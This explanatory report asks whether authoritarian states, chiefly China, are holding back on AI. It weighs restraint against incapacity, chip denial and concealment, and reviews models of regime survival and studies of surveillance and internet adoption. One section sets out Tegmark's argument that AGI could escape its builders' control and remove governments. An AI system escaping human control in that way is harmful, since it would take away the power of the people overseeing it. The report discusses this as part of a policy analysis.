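# Testing claims that authoritarian states are holding back on AI

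## What is claimed, and what would count as restraint

Researchers disagree about whether authoritarian governments build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) more cautiously than other governments do. Several of these governments call their own approach careful. Some outside observers also expect caution, because rulers who keep power by limiting what people can say may fear AI that produces uncensored speech, and may fear AI that nobody controls even more. China supplies most of the evidence because it trains the most capable models of any authoritarian state. Russia, the Gulf monarchies and the Soviet Union offer comparisons.

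Whether China is holding back by choice matters to democracies deciding whether to slow their own AI work. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes and questions this argument. If China is holding back by choice, it could erase part of that lead by speeding up, but if something is preventing it from going faster, the lead will last until that obstacle is gone.

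Restraint means choosing to build, release or use less AI than one could. A country that trains no models because it has no chips is not showing restraint. Regime survival, a term used throughout the debate, is a ruling group's aim of staying in power against both popular revolt and rivals inside the state. Information controls, another recurring term, are the censorship, surveillance and licensing that limit what people can say, read and publish.

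### Where the claim comes from

Sometimes a government itself claims to be holding back. In Washington in September 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that "AI must be kept under human control". Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither China nor the United States agreed to slow anything down. Xi's statement is about who controls AI and sets no limit on how much of it China builds.

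Other people infer restraint from what rulers want. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark told a conference in 2024 that no government gains from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all tasks better than people, if AGI then takes away the government's power. This argument gives rulers a motive for restraint but doesn't show that they are holding back, because they may misjudge their interests or may not believe that they would lose control.

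Analysts can also look for restraint in what a state does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, look at spending. They see no sign of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and conclude that China is not racing towards it. Slow adoption could also reflect restraint, but it can have other causes. *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports a Microsoft estimate that 15.4% of working-age adults in China used AI tools in the first half of 2025, against 26.3% in the United States. An article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika summarised in Russian, also found Chinese uptake shallow and slow, and attributed it to a weak software market and poor digitisation.

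### Four things a state could hold back on

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what a government is holding back on. It can hold back on training the most capable models, releasing them to the public, using AI domestically, or using it in the armed forces.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time. Training one depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to make and run AI models. This comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. A state that held back on compute would leave chips idle or unbought, or cap the size of training runs.

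Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. A developer can keep a model in-house, sell access to it, or publish it with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and examine its parameters. According to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing in July 2026 whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models, in the same week that Xi promised to promote Chinese open-source models abroad. Such a restriction would limit release but not training, and a government might even impose it because training had gone so well.

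Domestic use of AI covers very different activities, including surveillance and censorship, chatbots, and manufacturing. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe how Chinese authorities have filled public spaces with facial-recognition cameras and run automated filters over social media in real time. The same authorities can still make a chatbot wait for a licence. In industry, the share of Chinese firms using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year, according to IDC figures cited by China Innovation Watch in *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). China Innovation Watch thought the rise was steep enough to need scrutiny.

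Military use is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, and caution about civilian use is poor evidence of military restraint. A state could keep chatbots from its citizens and still put the same technology into drones. Chinese leaders want AI to advance military capabilities as well as the economy, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025).

The United States shows that a country can lead in developing AI and rank much lower in using it without any government restraint. In late 2025 it led the world in frontier models and infrastructure but ranked 24th in the share of people using AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

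A claim also needs a date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which the Chinese Communist Party loosens its control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, an accurate description of Chinese policy in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, could mislead a reader two years later.

### Other reasons a state may look restrained

Five rival explanations can produce the same modest-looking AI programme. They part company in what else an outsider should be able to find.

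| Explanation | Why the state does less, or seems to | What an outsider should see |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | It could do more and decides against it | Refused or idle capacity, domestic as well as foreign; limits that stay in place when supply improves |
| Incapacity | It lacks money, engineers or digital groundwork | Attempts that fail or stay shallow; the same lag in technologies that threaten no ruler |
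| Foreign denial | Other states withhold chips or tools | Smuggling, stockpiling and renting abroad; a jump in purchases when controls loosen |
| Industrial policy | It protects domestic suppliers or cuts waste | Limits on foreign goods next to subsidies for domestic ones |
| Different priorities | It expects more from other kinds of AI | Thin spending at the frontier, heavy spending elsewhere |
| Concealment | It does more than it shows | Public quiet, with chips, electricity or staff that the visible programme cannot account for |

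China offers some support for most of these explanations at once, so a single indicator settles little. Some of the evidence points to incapacity. According to Minval Politika, small Chinese hospitals that tried to use the DeepSeek model found that they had no information systems able to collect the data it needed, and many rural clinics still kept records on paper. Cloud computing lags too. Chinese utilisation is about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, according to figures from a state-backed think tank cited in DigiChina's *Forum*. Routine cloud uses such as payroll software don't threaten the government's hold on power, so where AI trails by about as much as the cloud does, fear of AI can explain little of the gap.

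Foreign denial leaves a more distinctive trace, which analysts call unmet demand. Firms try to get more compute than suppliers or governments allow. RAND lists stockpiling, chip smuggling and data centres that Chinese firms have built from Mexico to Malaysia, and notes that ByteDance and Baidu complain of shortages. Firms may also use remote access, which means renting computing power in a foreign data centre. All this counts against voluntary restraint, but it is evidence of what companies want, and a government could in principle be more cautious than the companies it rules. How far officials tolerate or encourage the workarounds therefore matters as much as the workarounds themselves.

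Industrial policy is easier to mistake for restraint. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it, turning away compute that China could have had. Brookings, in *China is running multiple AI races*, says the motive was to protect the domestic chip industry, though a cautious government would also have limited imports. The current five-year plan could be misread in the same way. DigiChina explains that it reins in local officials who had built data centres to hit targets without regard to demand. An outsider counting building sites would see a slowdown, which planners would regard as a reduction in waste.

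Specialists openly disagree about whether China is prioritizing AGI. Kyle Chan, a China scholar, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at it, in Chan (2026), *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. Spending figures give this view some support. According to China Innovation Watch, 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025 went to robotics, while Brookings reports that four American companies alone announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces AGI through local initiatives from 2020 and a national plan of August 2025, and holds that Beijing is pursuing frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption together. Much of that case rests on official documents, which Qian warns foreigners routinely mistake for achievements. Such documents are relevant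 because intent is part of the dispute, but they are weaker evidence of capability.

Restraint is hard to distinguish from having different priorities. A government that puts its money into robots has, in a sense, chosen to build less frontier AI than it could. The two differ in how the government responds when returns change. If frontier models begin to offer better returns than robots, a government with other priorities will move its money into them, but a government that fears them will not.

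Concealment is the hardest alternative to rule out, because a state hiding its AI work would be as quiet in public as one holding back. Telling the two apart must depend on physical traces. Governments look for these with national technical means, their own tools for observing another state from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. Scholars and journalists rely on commercial satellite images, procurement notices and published models. Qian describes Americans who accept that China trails on every benchmark but still wonder whether it has some secret advantage. More benchmarks will not ease that worry, but it would help to estimate the detection probability, which is the chance that a hidden programme, if it existed, would have come to light by now.

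### The need for a democratic baseline

The claim that authoritarian states are slower needs a comparison group and a rule for sorting countries. The Varieties of Democracy project in Gothenburg sorts them into four categories, using ratings by thousands of country experts. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without the fairness or the freedom of speech and association needed for them to decide who rules. An electoral democracy meets those conditions, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive and protect civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though measurement error could put the number of autocracies anywhere from 84 to 105. It classes China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE),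 Saudi Arabia and Qatar as closed autocracies, and Russia and Singapore as electoral autocracies. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025.

These labels do not separate countries with high AI use from those with low use. The UAE led the world in the second quarter of 2026, with 73.3% of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, which draws on the same Microsoft series, puts Ireland, France and Norway just below 50%, and the United States and Germany near 33%. China's 15.4% in early 2025 is low compared with the American figure but close to the world average, which Microsoft put at 15.1% for the same months.

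Wealth complicates the comparison further. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that about 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, where far fewer people have internet access. Many autocracies are poor, so a fair test would compare each of them with democracies that have similar incomes and internet access. Otherwise, low use caused by poverty would be attributed to politics.

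Estimates of AI use are unreliable for the countries that matter most here. Microsoft estimates use from data that its own software collects, then adjusts for other devices. Our World in Data, in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), cautions that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. China's official internet survey found that 42.8% of the population had used generative AI by December 2025, which China Innovation Watch compares with an American survey figure of 54.6% of working-age adults. The American rate was about 1.7 times the Chinese rate in Microsoft's estimates, but about 1.3 times in the surveys. Some of the difference between these ratios may be real growth during 2025, and some arises because the Chinese survey figure is a share of the whole population while the American one is a share of working-age adults.

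Authoritarian states also differ in ways that bear on AI, so a finding about China may not hold for others. Carrozza and colleagues observe that China built its digital surveillance over decades on an existing network of neighbourhood committees and local police, whereas governments without such a network can now buy much of the technology ready-made. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

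### How much one observation should count

When several explanations are possible, the useful measure of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose an analyst thinks restraint and industrial policy are equally likely explanations for why a country has few AI chips. The government then declines foreign chips that it was free to buy. The analyst thinks such a refusal is 60% likely if the government is holding back on AI and 50% likely if it is shielding its own chipmakers. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, so the probability of restraint rises from 50% to about 55%. Next, the government orders its own chipmakers to produce fewer AI chips. Given the earlier refusal, the analyst expects this 30% of the time under restraint and 3% of the time under industrial policy, a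 ratio of 10. The odds of restraint are now 1.2 times 10, or 12 to 1, which makes it about 92% likely if these are the only two explanations. The same two events would do much less to distinguish restraint from concealment, since a government with a hidden programme might well stage both.

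## Why regime survival could slow AI adoption or speed it up

An analyst needs some idea of what a ruler intent on staying in power would do about AI to judge how probable a piece of evidence is if the state is holding back. Theorists disagree about what such a ruler would do. The ruler might refuse to build an AI that nobody can control, or block a technology that makes other groups richer and better organised, but might also welcome weapons that need fewer soldiers and software that identifies dissidents.

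### Fear of losing control to AI

When Tegmark said that no government gains from building an AGI that takes away its power, he added "including the Chinese government", according to Nextgov. The conclusion that rulers will therefore hold back needs five premises:

1. AGI would escape the control of whoever built it.
2. Rulers value keeping power above anything AGI could give them.
3. Rulers believe that AGI would escape control.
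4. Rulers can stop companies and agencies in their own country from building it.
5. Rulers do not fear a rival's AGI more than they fear their own.

Tegmark defends the first premise in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. He calls the contest between the West and China a suicide race because both sides would suffer a disastrous loss as soon as either built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up ahead of its rival. A ruler who is certain of this has no reason to race, since finishing first would bring no advantage.

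A ruler who isn't certain that AGI would escape control may reason differently. Suppose a ruler thinks any AGI has a 50% chance of escaping control and removing every government from power. If the AGI stays under control, the ruler is safe having built it first, but has only a 20% chance of staying in office if a rival did. The ruler keeps power if neither side builds AGI and has a 50% chance of keeping it by building alone, so abstaining is better when the rival abstains. But if the rival is going to build regardless, abstaining leaves the ruler with a 10% chance, and racing with even odds of finishing first raises it to 30%. Tegmark expects racing to make both sides cut corners on safety, which would lower the 30%, but in this example racing would have to push the risk of losing control above 83% before abstaining became the better choice. What the ruler expects the rival to do can therefore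 matter more than how dangerous the ruler thinks AGI is.

The fourth premise looks more likely to hold in China than in most countries, but a government that can close a company still has to know what the company is training. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) says that since 2022 Chinese regulators have made large platforms register their recommendation algorithms and report changes. That register covers services offered to the public, so it wouldn't reveal a model that a laboratory kept to itself.

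So far, neither superpower's leaders have acted as if they accept the whole argument. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes an AI race between the two, limited only by money and physical constraints, with little sign of an arms control agreement. Leaders may doubt that AGI would escape control, or fear the other side more.

The argument applies to any government that wants to keep power, so even if every premise held, it would give no reason to expect authoritarian states to be slower than democracies. It also covers only AI that nobody can control. Tegmark favours what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems for specific tasks, so a government he had fully persuaded could still build facial-recognition networks and armed drones.

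### When rulers block new technology

Some rulers obstructed new technology long before AI, even when it would have made them richer. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain this with a political replacement effect. Rulers block a useful innovation if it makes them more likely to lose power, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them for losing it.

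An innovation can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival group, as factories enriched the nineteenth-century middle class. It may also move unrest to unfamiliar places, so that a ruler who used to know which regions to garrison has to spread troops thinly.

In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then replace the ruler if that leaves them better off, after allowing for a cost of replacement that varies at random. The ruler's built-in advantage, μ, raises this cost. A further number, γ, measures how much of the advantage adoption would destroy, with γ = 1 meaning none. The ruler's chance of survival is ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking, with both kept between 0 and 1. The α − 1 comes off because citizens who miss out on the technology have a reason to install someone who will adopt it. The ruler blocks when

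½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ).

The right-hand side contains an extra α because a ruler who adopts and survives has a larger economy to tax. For example, a technology might raise output by 10% (α = 1.1), with γ at 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if ruler adopts | That chance times output of 1.1 | Chance of survival if ruler blocks (output stays at 1) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
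| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Adopt |
| 0.35 | 85% | 0.94 | 100% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage over rivals adopts AI because citizens would otherwise replace them with someone who will. A fully entrenched ruler also adopts it, because doing so doesn't threaten their hold on power. Blocking AI benefits only rulers in between, which with these numbers means those whose advantage, μ, is between about 0.08 and 0.41. A more authoritarian government therefore won't necessarily adopt AI more slowly.

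Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block a new technology when holding office brings them income that the technology would not increase, such as rents from feudal estates. They are less likely to block it when workers are well educated, because educated workers make new industry more productive.

Foreign danger weakens the case for blocking, since a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose the middle ruler in the table has a 50% chance of escaping invasion after blocking and a 55% chance after adopting. Blocking is then worth 1 × 0.50, or 0.50, and adopting is worth 0.94 × 0.55, or just over 0.51, so the ruler switches. But a less secure ruler, with μ at 0.2, would keep blocking no matter how dangerous the neighbour was, because the technology raises the chance of escaping invasion by a tenth at most. Fear of a rival pushes a ruler to adopt AI only as far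 as the ruler thinks AI would help against that rival.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century industrialisation. Russia built a single railway line under Nicholas I (1825–1855). After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor started building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Emperor Francis I of Austria rejected a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Britain, and after 1850 in Germany, landowners felt secure enough to let industry grow. On a scale where Britain's industrialisation per head in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 6 to 20.

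Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation speculative and say it needs statistical testing. They had no separate measure of how secure each ruling group was, and without one the model can fit almost any outcome. The same problem arises with China, where an analyst should expect the Communist Party to adopt AI if they consider it fully entrenched, but to block some adoption if they consider it moderately insecure. Competition with the United States makes adoption more likely in both cases.

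The model also assumes that a new technology never strengthens the ruler's hold on power, but surveillance AI might. In that case, γ would fall below 1 and the ruler would never gain from blocking the technology.

Rulers can also adopt a technology while limiting who benefits from it. Japan industrialised quickly after an American fleet arrived in 1853, but the government left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families it kept in close contact with. A government today could leave advanced AI to a few firms it supervises in the same way. Outsiders who saw it refuse licences to everyone else might conclude that it was holding back, even while the total amount of AI grew.

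### Replacing soldiers who might disobey

Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by refusing to stop an uprising. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little motive to save the old one.

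AI might reduce the number of soldiers a ruler has to trust. The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes this case in CNAS's *Who’ll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) and again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). His premise is that autocrats distrust their people and often their armed forces. A fighter squadron puts weapons in the hands of pilots who could turn them on the government. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled aircraft, a few loyalists could run larger units from central command posts. Horowitz concludes that distrust could lead autocracies to increasingly embrace AI.

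Similar reasoning applies to the police. Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) considers riot-control robots that still need human operators. A government could need fewer operators than riot police, and digital records would make the operators easier to supervise. If they worked unarmed in a few buildings, a small number of armed loyalists could control them.

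Horowitz recognises that autocrats like to centralise the use of force, so they may not want to delegate it to machines. He expects their distrust of people to outweigh this reluctance, other things being equal, but he has no data on how autocrats weigh the two. Automation also undermines a common defence against coups, which is to keep several armed organisations that can check one another. If a handful of operators control most of the weapons, a plotter has fewer people to win over. Some Chinese officers also have doubts about relying on AI.

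Rulers can avoid part of this conflict by choosing remote-controlled weapons instead of autonomous ones. A drone that a trusted operator flies from a command post replaces a pilot without letting software decide when to fire. Rulers concerned with regime survival therefore have a stronger reason to buy uncrewed weapons than weapons that choose their own targets, and an outsider should count the two separately.

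McMahon and Slantchev question whether a strong army is as dangerous as the dilemma implies. A general who seizes power must then face the country's enemies, so a coup is worth less when those enemies are strong. In their model, a force of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the army has strength 3 and the ruler's guard has strength 1, a coup has a 75% chance of success. Suppose that holding supreme power is worth 1 to the general, that the general's present position is worth 0.4, and that attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.1.

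Against an enemy of strength 1, the general wins the later fight 75% of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.30, and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1, or about 0.46, so the general rebels. Against an enemy of strength 9, the general wins the later fight only 25% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.10 and a coup about 0.09, so the general stays loyal. In a published correction, McMahon and Slantchev cite some evidence for this pattern. One study found coups less likely during wars, and another found the same for crises.

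If a serious foreign threat keeps generals loyal, a ruler who faces one has less need to replace them with machines but more need for effective weapons. In the model, the dilemma returns when generals know more than the ruler about how serious the threat is. AI could narrow that gap if it gave the ruler independent intelligence, or widen it if the generals ran the system. McMahon and Slantchev also point out that some equipment, such as submarines, helps against foreign enemies but is not much use in a coup. Automating the units that guard the capital would therefore be stronger evidence that a ruler fears disloyalty than automating submarines would.

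Nuclear weapons are a harder case to interpret. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may accept more risk from AI in nuclear systems because AI reduces the number of people who could disobey a launch order. But he also expects states to take more risks when they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Russia has said it is developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, and Horowitz links Russian interest in such systems to its perceived weakness in conventional forces. A democracy with the same weakness might make the same choice.

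### Errors in surveillance

Surveillance seems to be the use of AI that a ruler worried about losing power would want most, and researchers who studied Chinese police procurement found that purchases of facial-recognition AI rose after local unrest. But Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI surveillance helps rulers less than they hope. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may provoke a backlash, while raising it reduces false alarms but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

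The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Sensitivity is the share of opponents that a system flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it leaves alone. If 1,000 out of one million people are real opponents and both rates are 99%, the system flags 990 opponents and 9,990 innocent people, so only 9% of those flagged are opponents. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as these illustrative settings show.

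| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged | Opponents as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 95% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 99% | 99% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High | 90% | 99.9% | 100 | 999 | 47% |

Better AI could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can. If it raised specificity to 99.99% and kept sensitivity at 99%, the system would flag only about 100 innocent people, and 91% of everyone flagged would be opponents. Keeping the original test and rechecking everyone it flagged with a second, equally accurate and independent test would give almost the same result. Real tests are rarely independent, though, because coded language that causes an error in one will often cause the same error in another.

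Their other two reasons for doubting that AI will solve the problem are more convincing. People change their behaviour once they learn what a system is designed to detect, for example by leaving their phones at home. Officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. Both make it hard for a ruler even to find out how accurate the system is.

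How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the police do next. Detaining 9,990 innocent people would create many grievances, but quietly reading their messages might create few. Rulers can even benefit from a system that works badly, as long as people believe it monitors everything and censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the effect to fade once people see the system fail.

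Their main example is the Health Code, which gave people in China a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against lockdowns spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government announced that it would greatly relax its pandemic rules. The example is weak evidence for the calibration dilemma because the Health Code was meant to control infection, not predict dissent, the Henan case was deliberate abuse, and the protesters were angry about lockdowns as a whole.

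Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps rulers identify known individuals, filter predictable content and sort leads for human investigators. If their argument is right, rulers have little reason to refuse surveillance AI and would probably use it while alternating between strict and loose settings, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. An outsider who looked only during a loose period could mistake the loose setting for restraint.

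### Predictions for four uses of AI

Of these motives, only fear of losing control clearly favours restraint in frontier training, and only if all five premises hold. A ruler who worries about popular revolt is more likely to target public chatbots than frontier training, because chatbots give ordinary people information and help with organising. Chatbot filters would also face a version of the calibration dilemma, since a filter strict enough to stop nearly every forbidden answer would block many harmless ones. Such a ruler would therefore impose tight rules on chatbots, whether or not the ruler was also holding back on frontier training.

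| Use of AI | Fear of losing control to AI | Fear that technology helps rivals | Distrust of soldiers and police | Calibration dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Adopt, if people can control it | Adopt, because it strengthens the ruler | Adopt, to watch the security forces as well as the public | Adopt, with swings between strict and loose settings |
| Public chatbots | Allow, if people can control them | Restrict if the ruler is moderately insecure; allow more if foreign competition is strong | No clear prediction | Allow with filters that block too much or too little |
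| Military autonomy | Adopt narrow systems; keep AGI out of command | Adopt if it would help against a serious foreign threat | Adopt uncrewed weapons under loyal operators; be more cautious about letting software decide when to fire | No clear prediction |
| Frontier training | Hold back, if all five premises hold | Continue if foreign competition is strong, through firms that the ruler can supervise | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

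## Studies of whether authoritarian states adopt technology more slowly

The predictions above suggest that rulers who want to stay in power welcome AI for monitoring the public. If so, their police should buy more of it after unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* using Chinese procurement records. Most research on slower adoption is about the internet, an older technology that gave the public a new way to communicate.

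### Police purchases of facial recognition in China

Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and collected the government contracts some of them had won. Police and other security agencies had issued 28,023 of these contracts to 1,095 of the firms.

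Prefectures, the level of government below provinces, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The quarterly average was 1.7 contracts.

This pattern alone could mislead, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each prefecture with itself over time, removed changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter, and controlled for local output, population and government revenue. They also found that purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then faded, so the police seem to have reacted to unrest more than prepared for it.

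The main argument for causation relies on the weather. When protests are breaking out around China, a thunderstorm can change the chance of one in a particular prefecture, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition three months later. If purchases also rise after the unrest that weather helps to predict, local prosperity is a less likely explanation. Beraja and colleagues started with 18 weather variables and let an algorithm choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, which left less room for picking ones that favored a particular result. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

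The larger figure is fragile because the method splits the data at random and the published estimates come from one split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simpler comparison. Weather alone does not predict unrest well, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere in China. But several other ways of estimating the result gave the same direction, and the police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs. A ruler who wanted to depend on fewer police would make these changes, but a department trying to save money might make them too.

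It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures that already had more police AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had a much smaller effect that could easily have been chance. This counts against the idea that places with well-run, technology-minded governments simply have less unrest. But both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between them is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.12 if they are treated as independent, so it could also be due to chance.

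Carrozza and colleagues doubt that surveillance works as well as its buyers hope, citing figures from the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, that show recorded dissent in China has kept rising. Dissent could rise even if facial recognition prevents some protests, since unpaid wages and land seizures may cause others. Officials kept buying the technology, which matters more for the question of whether authoritarian states are holding back on AI.

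The purchases also seem to have sped up the industry. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues suggest that police contracts gave firms revenue and large government datasets that they could reuse in other products. Firms with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a place with similar unrest.

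It is less certain how much of this came from police work. Firms that won security contracts again produced about ten more products than firms that won non-security contracts. After adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference fell to four, which could be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment removes too much, because large contracts are one way police demand helps firms. When they used weather to identify areas with unrest, the adjusted difference was still four but was unlikely to be due to chance. The software that sorted products by intended customer was right only about 72% of the time, so the division between government and commercial products is imprecise.

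These results are strong evidence against a general Chinese reluctance to use AI, at least in the years before ChatGPT. They are not evidence about chatbots or frontier models, because the data cover only facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues say they cannot tell whether growth in facial recognition came at the expense of other kinds of AI. A study of one country also cannot show that autocracy was the cause, since police in a democracy might buy cameras after a riot too.

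### The internet in the 1990s

The case that authoritarian states are cautious about new technology is stronger for the internet. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, tracked its spread across more than 180 countries from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, an average of 12% of people in democracies were online, compared with 2% in autocracies. Much of that gap reflects wealth, but democracies were ahead at every level of income.

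| Income group, 2000 | Online in democracies | Online in autocracies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7 |
| Middle | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| High | nearly 30% | 17% | 1.8 |

Milner argues that autocrats had more reason than democratic leaders to slow the spread of the internet, and more freedom to do it. The internet let people read uncensored news and organise, and a ruler who did not face competitive elections could restrict it with little political risk. Some did so openly, as when Cuba gave access mainly to approved institutions and Jordan kept prices so high that fewer than 30,000 people were online around 2000. Blocking sites and watching users also slowed adoption indirectly, because people had less reason to go online and companies had less reason to invest in connections that the government might later restrict.

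To test this, Milner used a statistical model to compare each country with its own past and see whether internet use grew faster when the country became more democratic, after allowing for income, population, urbanisation and the worldwide spread of the technology. Each extra point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with about 3% more users. If that held along the whole scale, moving from complete autocracy to full democracy would nearly double the number of users. The result held for three different measures of democracy, and when Milner counted computers connected to the internet instead of users.

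The result is hard to apply to China, because a model that compares countries with their own past can estimate the effect of regime type only from countries whose regime changed. China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia stayed firmly authoritarian throughout the decade, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Most of the information comes from countries that were becoming either more or less democratic, and many of those were opening their economies at the same time. The model also contains no measure of censorship or access restrictions, so it cannot confirm that these caused the delay. Milner notes that earlier work disagreed. In a comparison of countries in 2000, the political scientist Pippa Norris found that the effect of democracy became insignificant once she allowed for social and economic differences.

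### Did the gap last?

Autocracies that are slow to adopt a technology may not stay cautious about it. Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, argues that democracies adopted the internet first because they were better at innovation, but that autocracies adopted it at comparable rates once the economic benefits outweighed the political risk. China fits this account well. It had very few people online in 2000 and has more than a billion today, under one of the world's strictest censorship systems.

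Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats*, compared autocracies and found that the governments most determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. If fear of free information had held the internet back, these governments should have been the slowest to introduce it. Rød and Weidmann also found no effect of the internet on movement towards democracy. They describe this as moderate support for the view that autocrats treated the internet as a tool of repression.

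This is consistent with Milner, since autocracies could lag behind democracies on average while the most controlling autocracies moved ahead of the others. But it weakens the explanation that autocracies lagged because they feared free information. Some of these governments may have expected to be able to control the internet even before they let people use it. In the late 1990s the UAE and Saudi Arabia sent traffic through a few access points where officials could filter it, and Singapore filtered heavily too.

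Generative AI has been in wide public use only since the end of 2022, so estimates from 2025 describe it at about the stage the internet had reached in the mid-1990s. A researcher who assumed then that the internet gap would last would have been wrong about China.

### AI imports and AI use

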